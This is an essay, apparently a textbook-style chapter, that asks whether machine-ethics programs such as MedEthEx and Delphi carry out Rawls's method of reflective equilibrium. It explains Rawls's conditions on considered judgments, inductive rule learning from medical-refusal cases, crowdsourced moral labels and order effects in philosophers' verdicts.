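# Inducing moral principles from cases as a computational model of reflective equilibrium

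## What reflective equilibrium asks for, and the claim that a machine can do it

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's moral principles agree with her judgments about what is right, she having been willing to revise either in light of the other. The term also refers to the method of seeking that state. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, coined the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it far more often than they mention it.

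Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen were early researchers in machine ethics, a field that tries to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. In 2006 they claimed that seeking reflective equilibrium is suitable work for a machine. They described Rawls's approach as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisations on further cases, and repeating. They thought a person would soon find this too difficult, but a computer would not.

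Three years later Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, restated the idea for general readers and explained the need for it. They follow the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, preventing harm and returning favours. Each holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. The Andersons object that people may have no intuition about a case, or may disagree, and that they tend to stress whichever duty lets them do what they want. A machine has no intuition to consult. So the Andersons wanted an explicit principle for resolving conflicts between duties, and turned to Rawls for a way of finding one. Their program took ethicists' verdicts on a few cases in which a patient refuses treatment, and induced a rule for when the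 doctor should challenge the refusal. The Andersons believe that the rule was implicit in the ethicists' verdicts, but that nobody had stated it.

The Andersons carefully write that Rawls "inspired" their solution. A program can be inspired by a method without carrying it out, so differences from Rawls don't by themselves show that the Andersons said anything false. But they then summarise Rawls in terms that fit their program almost exactly, which invites the conclusion that the program does what Rawls described. This stronger claim is more interesting, and whether it is true depends on what Rawls's method involves.

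### A judgment gives way, and a principle gives way

The Andersons give an everyday example of conflicting duties. A woman has promised her elderly parents that she will clean their gutters today. As she is leaving, a friend to whom she owes a favour rings to ask for a ride because the friend's car has broken down.

Suppose the person starts with the principle that one must always keep a promise, but the friend is stuck at the side of a fast road in freezing weather, and the gutters could wait until tomorrow. The person judges that she should go to the friend. This is a case judgment, a verdict on what is right in one situation, and she is surer of it than of her principle. So she revises the principle to say that one must keep a promise unless breaking it prevents serious harm.

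Then she remembers that last month she promised to help a colleague move house, but cancelled to go to a party instead. At the time she saw nothing wrong with this, since the colleague had other helpers. Under her new principle, it was wrong. She could amend the principle again to exempt promises to people who have other help, but she can't accept that exception when she imagines herself as the one waiting with the boxes. She also notices that she only thought of it because she wanted to go to the party. This time she revises her judgment of the case instead of the principle, and concludes that she acted wrongly.

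Her principle and her two verdicts now agree, though the next awkward case could upset that agreement. In both conflicts, dropping either the principle or the judgment would have restored consistency, so she could not choose between them by logic alone. She kept whichever she found more credible on reflection, and the second time it helped that she could explain how she had come to make the mistake. A procedure that always resolved such conflicts in the same direction would be much easier to program, but it would omit either her revision of the principle or her revision of the judgment.

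### From Goodman's rules of inference to Rawls

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, credit the American philosopher Nelson Goodman with proposing the method of mutual adjustment in the mid-1950s and Rawls with later naming it. Goodman wanted to know what could justify the rules of deductive and inductive inference, and his answer was that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it licenses an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, explains that Goodman thought philosophers should stop insisting on a sharp line between justifying induction and describing how people ordinarily practise it.

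Rawls had already taken a similar route in ethics. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asks whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests, and he takes inductive logic as his model. Just as a logician looks for criteria for how far to believe a theory given the evidence, the moral philosopher looks for principles for deciding whether to carry out an action given the situation and the interests affected.

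Rawls's procedure begins with competent judges, who are people of normal intelligence, well informed, reasonable and able to imagine other people's interests as their own. He keeps only their considered judgments, the verdicts they made under conditions that favour judging well. The central task, which he calls explication, is to find a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict as the judges in each case. The principles must be general and expressible in ordinary language. They should also be few, since nothing is gained if every case needs its own principle.

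Rawls illustrates this with the Inquisition. One of his proposed principles forbids denying one person's claim for the sake of another's unless there is good evidence that the two claims will interfere with each other. The inquisitors held that heretical teaching increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. No ordinary inductive evidence supported this, so by this principle their proceedings were unjust. Rawls deliberately uses a case on which informed opinion has settled, so that he can check his principles against it.

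Matching the verdicts is only the beginning of the justification, though. Rawls sets four tests for a principle:

- It belongs to a successful explication of the considered judgments of competent judges.
- Competent judges come to accept it freely after open discussion, and after comparing it with their own considered judgments.
- It resolves cases that people already find perplexing, such as the problem of punishment, and new ones as they arise, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable.
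- It can hold its own against some considered judgments, so that where the two conflict the judges come to regard the judgment as the mistake.

### The paper the Andersons cite

The Andersons attribute "reflective equilibrium" to Rawls and cite his 1951 article rather than *A Theory of Justice*, but the term does not appear in that article. Mikhail also notes its absence, and argues that the 1951 and 1971 accounts differ in much more than vocabulary.

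In 1951 Rawls required the principles to fit what a whole class of competent judges would say, and he expected individual quirks to cancel out. In 1971 he looked instead for the best description of a person's own sense of justice, which he defined as the account that matches her judgments after she has weighed several rival accounts and either revised her judgments or held to them. Revision had been the last of four tests in 1951, but was now part of the definition. The 1951 article also admitted only verdicts on actual conflicts of interest, whereas by the mid-1970s Rawls allowed considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to abstract conditions on moral theories.

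The book also gives principles a source of support that the article lacks. Rawls argues that the right principles of justice are those people would choose in a fair situation, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own talents and social position from them. He then adjusts either the description of this situation or the considered judgments until the principles it yields match the judgments. On Mikhail's reading, Rawls calls the result *reflective* because we know both which principles our judgments conform to and the premises from which those principles follow. A program that outputs an explicit rule supplies the first kind of knowledge, but not the second if the rule rests only on the verdicts it was built to fit.

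Citing the earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, makes the Andersons' claim somewhat easier to defend. Explication, as Rawls defines it in this 1951 paper, is quite close to what a rule-learning program produces, which is a compact set of general rules that reproduces a list of verdicts. Rawls also flatly denies that there are any mechanical methods of discovery, which may seem awkward for the claim. But he adds near the end that he is describing how to justify principles, and that finding them will take some ingenuity. He does not restrict where that ingenuity comes from, so a principle found by a program can face the four tests just as well as one devised by a philosopher.

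The method in the 1951 article that the Andersons cite involves more than generalising, testing and repeating. It also includes the judges' free acceptance of the principles, and it allows the principles to override some of their judgments. The Andersons' summary, which ends with a principle that "agrees with intuition", omits both. Pointing this out doesn't hold a 2006 program to a standard that Rawls only set later, because both were already in the 1951 article.

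### Narrow and wide

*A Theory of Justice* also draws a distinction that matters a great deal for the machine claim. A person might consider only principles that roughly fit her existing judgments and smooth out a few irregularities, or she might consider every principle to which she could plausibly conform her judgments, together with the philosophical arguments for each. In the second case, her sense of justice may change radically. Rawls named these narrow and wide reflective equilibrium in a 1975 paper. He thought moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, but conceded that nobody can work through all the alternatives. Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the distinction, explicitly included background theories, which are moral or non-moral theories that support or undermine a principle independently of the case judgments.

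The person with the gutters has so far reached a narrow equilibrium at best. To widen it, she would have to ask, for example, whether promises matter in themselves or only because keeping them usually does more good than breaking them. She might also look at what psychologists know about how people judge their own broken promises. Either could reopen questions she thought she had settled.

The narrow form is much more exposed to a standard criticism. Brun and colleagues quote Richard Brandt's 1985 complaint that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Defenders can reply that wide equilibrium brings in considerations that did not come from the initial judgments and could overturn them. They can't say this of a procedure that only generalises from verdicts and checks the result against more verdicts. Such a procedure may still be useful,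 since people often don't know what principle their verdicts imply. But if the verdicts contain a shared prejudice, the procedure will most likely make it clearer without correcting it.

### Tool, model or reasoner

The claim that a machine can carry out reflective equilibrium could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The claim could mean that the program is a tool for a person seeking equilibrium. She supplies the judgments, the program finds a principle that fits them, and she decides what to do about it. Much of the Andersons' writing fits this reading. They hoped that computers could *help* with the problem of conflicting duties, and they built MedEthEx, a system that advises users facing the kind of medical dilemma it was trained on. They also planned a program that would work with ethicists to find new morally relevant features whenever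 two cases had the same description but received different verdicts. Such a tool can be good even if it leaves out most of the method, provided that the person does the rest.

Alternatively, the program could be a model of someone seeking equilibrium, as a weather simulation is a model of a storm. Brun and colleagues describe such a model, by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter, and compare it to training a simple classifier. Each simulated agent has a "principle" that consists of a single point, and accepts any example within a set distance of that point. The examples arrive with labels that stand for intuitions. When a label and the principle disagree, the agent may shift its point or relabel the example. Agents also see how others have classified the same examples. In the simulations, denser communication made a group more likely to converge on one principle. Nobody could use such a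 principle to make a practical decision, but the test of a model is whether it captures the process it represents. This one, though very simple, allows intuitions as well as principles to be revised, which the Andersons' three-step description does not.

On the most ambitious reading, the program itself is the reasoner who reaches equilibrium. The Andersons' second application, EthEl, comes closest to suggesting this. It uses the induced principle to determine when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor, with no human deliberating in between. But applying a principle is different from arriving at it by reflection. In reflective equilibrium, the judgments are the deliberator's own views, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles that do not persuade the deliberator have no influence on the outcome. EthEl's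 verdicts came from ethicists, so if EthEl is the deliberator, it is hard to say what its own views were.

The tool reading is the easiest to defend and probably the closest to what the Andersons intended. But it is in tension with their argument that the task would overwhelm a person. If she can't follow the work, she can't weigh principle against judgment at each step, and the program starts to take over the reasoner's role by default. The tool reading still works in their case because the induced rule fits into one sentence, so a doctor can ask herself whether she believes it even if she could never have done the search that produced it.

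### The steps of the method

Dividing the method into steps makes the claim easier to judge on any of these readings, because a program could succeed at some steps and fail at others. People don't take the steps strictly in this order, and moving back and forth between them is part of the method.

1. Choose the judgments to start from. Someone has to decide whose verdicts count, on which cases and made under what conditions.
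2. Induce a principle that yields those verdicts, and repair it when a new case conflicts with it. The Andersons' summary of Rawls covers this step and little else.
3. Revise judgments. Where a principle and a case judgment conflict, it must be possible for the judgment to lose, and for a reason.
4. Consult background theories and rival principles, so that the favoured principle has some support besides its fit with the judgments that suggested it.
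5. Recognise equilibrium. Running out of cases, or out of ways to improve the fit, is not obviously the same as having reached agreement between principles and judgments.
6. Accept the result. Someone has to endorse the principles on reflection, and on the tool reading that someone is the user, who may never have held the judgments from which the program began.

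## Choosing the judgments to start from

The woman with the gutters changed her mind about cancelling on her colleague partly because she noticed how much she had wanted to go to the party. Rawls would have excluded her original verdict from the start, because she stood to gain by it. In *A Theory of Justice* he admits a judgment only if the person had the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer.

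Some philosophers would not filter the initial judgments. David Lewis regarded intuitions as opinions, some firmer than others, and was willing to begin with all of them. The risk is limited because reflective equilibrium allows bad judgments to be discarded later. A program that only fits rules to verdicts can correct very little, so its starting judgments need more care.

### Confidence and prior justification

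Rawls adds a confidence constraint, discarding judgments that people make with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that a shaky judgment will probably be rejected during reflection, but that this is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example in which principles P and Q each yield verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone weakly accepts all ten of P's verdicts. She accepts one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. Under the constraint, only the one confident verdict counts, so Q wins, although P does better in nine of the ten cases. Knight doesn't insist that P should win, since one very firm conviction might outweigh many faint ones, but he wants the person to do that weighing herself.

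Starting only from confident judgments can also protect a prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. The constraint would exclude that pull while keeping the commitments. T. M. Scanlon defends a more modest version of the constraint, in which confident judgments are just a practical place to begin.

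Rule-learning programs apply the constraint unusually strictly. Each training verdict is a plain yes or no, so the builders must either give a hesitant verdict full weight or leave it out.

A person can meet all these conditions and still be badly wrong, so some philosophers would admit only judgments that are already justified. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this requirement because they hope to settle what counts as a justification during the process, with all the relevant theories in view. Knight accepts a milder rule that excludes errors of logic and fact. The stronger requirement could also make the method redundant, since anyone who could certify moral judgments in advance would already have much of what the method is meant to provide. Builders who label their training verdicts "correct" commit themselves to something close to this requirement.

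### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls sets separate conditions for the judge and for the judgment. The judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls supposes that ordinary people, not just brilliant ones, have moral insight. The judge must also be reasonable, which means that he follows inductive standards in deciding what to believe, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He relies on his own experience to understand other people's interests where he can, and imagines those he has not experienced.

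Rawls defines competent judges without referring to their conclusions or principles. He wants it to count in a principle's favour that such judges seem to apply it intuitively, which would be circular if he had chosen them for applying it. He says ideologies make this mistake when they reserve moral knowledge for a particular race, class or institution.

Even a competent judge's verdict is a considered judgment only if it meets seven conditions:

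- The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of his verdict.
- He does not stand to gain by it personally.
- The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably an easy and familiar one. Hypothetical cases don't qualify.
- He has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
- He feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have given the same verdict on similar cases.
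- He did not reach the verdict by systematically and consciously applying ethical principles.

The last condition guards against circularity again. A verdict that someone derived from a principle cannot honestly test that principle.

### Convictions more general than any case

The induction systems accept only judgments about particular cases, as Rawls did before he allowed judgments at any level of generality. A general judgment, which a person actually holds, still differs from a principle in his sense, which is a proposed representation of her outlook.

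Suppose a nurse is certain that a patient's wealth should make no difference to whether a doctor overrides his refusal of treatment. She is less sure what to do about any particular refusal, since real cases have many details that might matter. In reflective equilibrium her conviction counts directly, and it would weigh heavily against a principle that favoured rich patients. A program that accepts only case judgments would need pairs of cases that differ only in wealth, with her verdict on each, but she is unsure of those verdicts. She knows that the two verdicts in a pair should be the same, but she can't enter that as a labelled example. If she guesses the labels, her firmest conviction gets only the weight of the examples she happened to supply.

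In practice the builders would probably leave wealth out of the case descriptions, so that no rule could mention it. The nurse would get what she wanted, but the program could not examine the decision to leave wealth out. General convictions enter the Andersons' systems in this way, through the choice of which duties describe a case. Rawls's best-known starting points, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance, are also general.

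### Verdicts from ethicists

MedEthEx and GenEth, a later Anderson program that helps ethicists derive principles in new fields, both learn from cases on which ethicists have a clear verdict. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* quotes the Andersons' account, in which the ethicists' intuitions determined both which action was preferable and how far each action satisfied or violated each duty. Expert judgment therefore shapes the description of a case as well as its label. The Andersons justify relying on ethicists by saying that long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas.

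Clear cases suit Rawls's conditions well, but Rawls did not require the judges to be ethicists, and ethicists' judgments may not meet his last condition. According to Hooker and Kim, the Andersons took the duties for their program from the biomedical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, and relied on two others, Buchanan and Brock, for the right answers. If Buchanan and Brock reached those answers by applying a worked-out theory of when to respect a refusal, a program that learns from the answers recovers part of that theory. The fit between the program's rule and the answers would then be weak evidence for the rule.

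### Verdicts from the crowd

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, started from ordinary people's judgments instead. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* presents Delphi, a language model trained to predict moral judgments about everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers, who are paid to label data online. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020.

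*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, adds that GPT-4 scored 79.5% without seeing any examples. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some. This suggests that part of Delphi's lead came from familiarity with how these particular annotators answer.

Both versions of the Delphi paper present the model as a realisation of Rawls's 1951 proposal, which they describe as collecting many people's judgments on many scenarios and finding the patterns in them. Rawls wanted judges of ordinary intelligence, so in one respect the crowd is closer to his proposal than a panel of ethicists is. Jiang and colleagues also argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values. But their annotators were mainly educated white Americans and judged one-line descriptions,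 whereas Rawls required real conflicts in which everyone concerned had been heard. Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters, also produces only answers, without principles that a person could compare with her own convictions.

Jiang and colleagues call their aim descriptive, meaning that Delphi predicts people's judgments without endorsing them. But they hold it to a different standard when they test for bias. They combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities to produce about 8,000 items, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's outputs contradicted 1.3% of them, with the strongest bias against poor and homeless people and people from some regions in conflict. The figure fell to 0.2% when the items were worded as what rights people *should* have. Extra training on selected judgments, mostly about social justice, reduced the two figures to 0.7% and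 0.1%. These repairs are sensible, but if the aim were only to predict the annotators' judgments, reproducing a prejudice they share would count as a success.

The journal version acknowledges that Delphi does not complete "both ends" of reflective equilibrium, and describes a hybrid system that goes further. The hybrid combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, then searches for the set of judgments that best satisfies the logical constraints between them. A rule can therefore override Delphi's prediction about a case such as committing genocide to create jobs. However, the rules were taken from Gert's theory and not derived from the crowd's judgments.

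Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reject the label "descriptive" for Delphi altogether. A survey reports how many people disapprove of something, whereas Delphi outputs a judgment that it is wrong, which is guidance on how to regard it. They add that disagreement among respondents is ordinary data for a survey but a contradiction in a system meant to give one verdict. Averaging the judgments doesn't help much either. The average guess of a crowd at a fair came close to the weight of an ox, but the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Where most people are prejudiced against Roma, the average of their judgments will be too. In the published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they conclude that such a model can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, as they judged at the time.

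Their claim that giving a moral judgment is normative in any context seems too strong. An output such as "most of our annotators would call this wrong" would only report the annotators' views. But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards morally better sentences, and in that use its judgments clearly served as a standard. A standard needs more support than an accuracy score, which bears only on the first of Rawls's four tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations still focus primarily on matching human judgments.

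### How far to trust the experts

Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions are a good foundation, because an intuition is not an argument. They also point out that the Andersons' system can't help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not decide such cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act, and that doing nothing is also a choice. They would rather derive rules from the requirement that a person's reasons for acting stay coherent if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way.

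Rawls could accept the first point, since on his account a considered judgment states a preference about the case without giving reasons. Hooker and Kim themselves depend on such judgments. To show that the Andersons mishandle autonomy, they imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison for the benefit of ten thousand others. The example works because readers already judge this to be wrong.

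Their doubts about reliability need evidence, and the review they cite is mostly about whether ethicists live by their beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) ran a more direct test in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found that the order of hypothetical cases shifted philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports their second experiment, which tested whether expertise or reflection would shrink the effect.

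The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, the agent diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which he shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which he releases someone through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to reflect and to consider other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

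Switch's average score rose from 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first to 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push's hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among the others. Reflection roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effects. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

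Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a disaster that threatened hundreds of lives. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when equivalent options gave the number who would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

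It is less clear that order affects principles. In the first study, 62% of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the other order. In the second, the figures were 59% and 62%.

A rule learner could still turn unstable verdicts into an unstable principle. An ethicist who considers Push first is more likely to treat Switch the same way, in which case the program doesn't need a rule that separates means from side effects. It may well need one if she considers Switch first. The program would output a tidy rule either way, and readers could not tell from the rule that it depended on the order of the questions.

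These philosophers were well informed, under no obvious stress and had nothing to gain, so ability, opportunity and desire did not protect them from order effects. Rawls's stricter 1951 conditions do better. They exclude hypothetical cases altogether, and their requirement that verdicts be stable would by itself exclude Switch but probably not Push. But stability has to be tested by comparing verdicts, because philosophers who reported stable opinions beforehand were no less affected by order. Builders could do this with fairly little effort by giving several ethicists the cases in different orders and setting aside the cases whose verdicts change.

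### Leaving the errors for later

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply to such findings that the method exists to correct its inputs. Rawls called even our firmest convictions only provisional fixed points. If a philosopher learns that her verdict on Switch depends on what she read beforehand, she can trust the verdict less and ask whether the difference between the two cases really matters to her.

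The Andersons can't simply adopt this reply. Their programs look for a rule that covers every positive example and no negative one, so the rule has to fit the mistaken verdicts too. A statistical learner such as Delphi is less sensitive to individual mistakes, since many careful annotators can outweigh a careless one, but if the annotators share a bias, the model will learn it.

Michael DePaul, a philosopher whom Knight discusses, distinguished a conservative form of the method from a radical one. In the radical form, a person can revise any judgment on reflection, however committed to it she was at the start. In the conservative form, she revises judgments only to remove conflicts among them, and her initial levels of commitment determine which ones she changes. DePaul said that once the starting judgments were in place, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest of the conservative work. He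 meant this as a criticism, because the conservative form seems to assume that we begin with as much moral truth as we will ever have. But even that machine would need data on how strongly the person held each judgment, which the ethicists' yes-or-no labels don't include.

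## Inducing a principle from cases and repairing it when a new case conflicts

After the starting judgments are set, the next step is to find a principle that yields them. MedEthEx found one from verdicts on a handful of patients. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe how the program worked and conclude that its principle lends credence to Rawls's method.

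MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. A rule should be complete, covering every positive example, and consistent, covering no negative one. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) explain in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, the builders also restrict the terms that a rule may contain, which narrows the search. In ethics, this restriction limits which moral principles the system can find. MedEthEx could only find principles about three duties, because its builders described every patient in terms of those three.

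Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming (ILP) partly because they didn't know in advance how the duties were related. The duties might form a ranking, or some groups of duties might behave differently from others. Logical rules can express many such relations, and a doctor can read them.

### Describing a refusal in numbers

The program handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

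Three prima facie duties are relevant to her choice: nonmaleficence (preventing harm to the patient), beneficence (improving his quality of life) and respect for his autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for fully satisfying it. If the treatment would prevent severe harm, trying again scores +2 on nonmaleficence and accepting scores −2. If it would prevent some harm, the scores are +1 and −1, and if no harm is at stake, both are 0. Beneficence is scored the same way.

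Autonomy has fewer possible values. Trying again always scores −1, since it goes against the patient's wishes without overriding them. Accepting his decision scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. For the decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand his situation and be free of external constraints, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, an irrational fear or values that are likely to change.

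Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. The doctor should accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept, since so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again.
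- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face. It has damaged his career and social life, but he is resigned to being an outcast. The doctor thinks he is depressed and should try again.

A separate conference paper on MedEthEx from the same year lists five training cases, adding one before these four, but these four are enough to produce the rule.

In the table, the three numbers are the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the duty differentials, which are the scores of the preferable action minus those of the other action.

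| Reason for refusal | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| False rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Denial of cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Resignation to a facial growth | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The ethicist has already done much of the moral thinking by this point. The hardest question about the man with the growth is probably whether his resignation is a symptom of depression or a settled attitude that others ought to respect. The ethicist answers it by entering +1 instead of +2 for autonomy. If the ethicist had entered +2, the rule that the program eventually finds would require the doctor to accept the man's refusal.

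### The search for a rule

Each verdict supplies two examples, because if accepting the religious refusal is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting it. Swapping the actions reverses the sign of every differential, so the religious case gives the positive example (−4, −4, +3) and the negative example (+4, +4, −3).

A rule consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for each duty differential. One action is preferable to another if the pair meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The search begins with a single clause whose minimums are as low as possible. Every pair of actions satisfies this clause, so the rule is complete but inconsistent, because it makes each action preferable to the other. The program then raises the minimums until the clause no longer covers any negative example. If this also excludes some positive examples,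 the program starts another clause for those.

Suppose it has seen only the religious refusal and the rumour. The two negative examples have autonomy differentials of −3 and −2, and the two positive ones have +3 and +2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough to separate them, and the other two minimums can stay where they were. Writing Δn, Δb and Δa for the differentials in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the rule is:

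Δa ≥ −1

Accepting always respects the patient's wishes more than trying again does, so in practice a doctor who follows this rule would accept every refusal. That is correct in both earlier cases but wrong for the man who denies his cancer. The doctor should try again with him, and the rule excludes the differentials for trying again, (+2, +2, −2). The rule also wrongly covers the negative example, in which accepting is treated as preferable.

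The program repairs the rule by making it more specific. After all four cases it has four clauses, and one action is preferable to another if any of them holds:

1. Δn ≥ −4 and Δb ≥ −4 and Δa ≥ 3
2. Δn ≥ −1 and Δb ≥ −3 and Δa ≥ −1
3. Δn ≥ 1 and Δb ≥ −4 and Δa ≥ −2
4. Δn ≥ −4 and Δb ≥ 3 and Δa ≥ −2

A minimum of −4 has no effect, because no differential can be lower. Each of the other minimums excludes particular negative examples. In clause 2, which covers the rumour case, the minimum of −1 for nonmaleficence excludes accepting the cancer patient's refusal. The minimum of −3 for beneficence excludes accepting the refusal of facial surgery, and the minimum for autonomy excludes pestering the man who believed the rumours.

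Under clause 1, the doctor should accept any fully autonomous refusal. Under clause 2, she should also accept other refusals if no harm will follow and the patient will not lose a great benefit. Under clauses 3 and 4, she should try again when the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would either prevent some harm or bring a great benefit. Anderson and colleagues summarize the clauses by saying that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it involves any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

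### All eighteen combinations

Autonomy has two possible levels, and harm and benefit have three each, so the dilemma has only 18 distinct profiles. In nine of them the refusal is fully autonomous, and the rule's verdict is always to accept it. The table shows the other nine, with the training cases in italics.

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Great benefit |
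|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | Accept | *Accept* | *Try again* |
| Some harm | Try again | *Try again* | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The rule therefore recommends trying again in 7 profiles and accepting in 11, and it never recommends both. Anderson and Anderson (2009) report that it gives the correct answer in all 14 profiles it was not trained on.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 profiles can be settled without any learning. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should surely accept one with less serious consequences, which settles eight. Similar reasoning settles four more, because if she should try again when some harm and some benefit are at stake, she should also try again when more of either is at stake. In the remaining two, the refusal is not fully autonomous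 and the treatment would prevent harm without bringing any further benefit. A rule that gave the opposite answer in both would fit the training cases equally well.

Those two profiles are important even though there are only two. Anderson and colleagues point out that the rule supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence weighs more than beneficence. Under the rule, preventing a slight harm is enough reason to challenge a refusal, but a slight benefit is not. The ethicists' verdict on the rumour case supports the part about slight benefit. The part about slight harm comes from the program restricting as few duties as it can, because the only training case with a slight harm also had a slight benefit at stake.

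The four cases show that the principle can't be a weighted sum of the duties. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as multiplying each duty by a fixed weight and choosing the action with the higher total, but no fixed weights produce all four verdicts. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The cancer verdict requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The religious verdict requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so *n* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *a*. Both can't be true if autonomy has a positive weight. A person who holds both verdicts must be treating full autonomy as a threshold, though she may not have realised it before seeing the arithmetic.

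Even this result depends on the scale. If the ethicist had scored acceptance of a fully autonomous refusal at +10 instead of +2, weights of ¾ for nonmaleficence, ¾ for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would fit all four verdicts.

### A case that no rule can fit

The repair that followed the cancer case changed only the minimums and the number of clauses, not the description of patients. Anderson and colleagues regard this as in the spirit of reflective equilibrium, which permits changing principles when new cases require it. But this kind of repair doesn't always work.

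Suppose another patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. He too will probably die without it, his beliefs are equally long-standing, and he understands the consequences just as well. This time the ethicists think the doctor should try again. The scores are the same as for the first religious refusal, so the new positive example is (+4, +4, −3), which is already on the list as a negative example.

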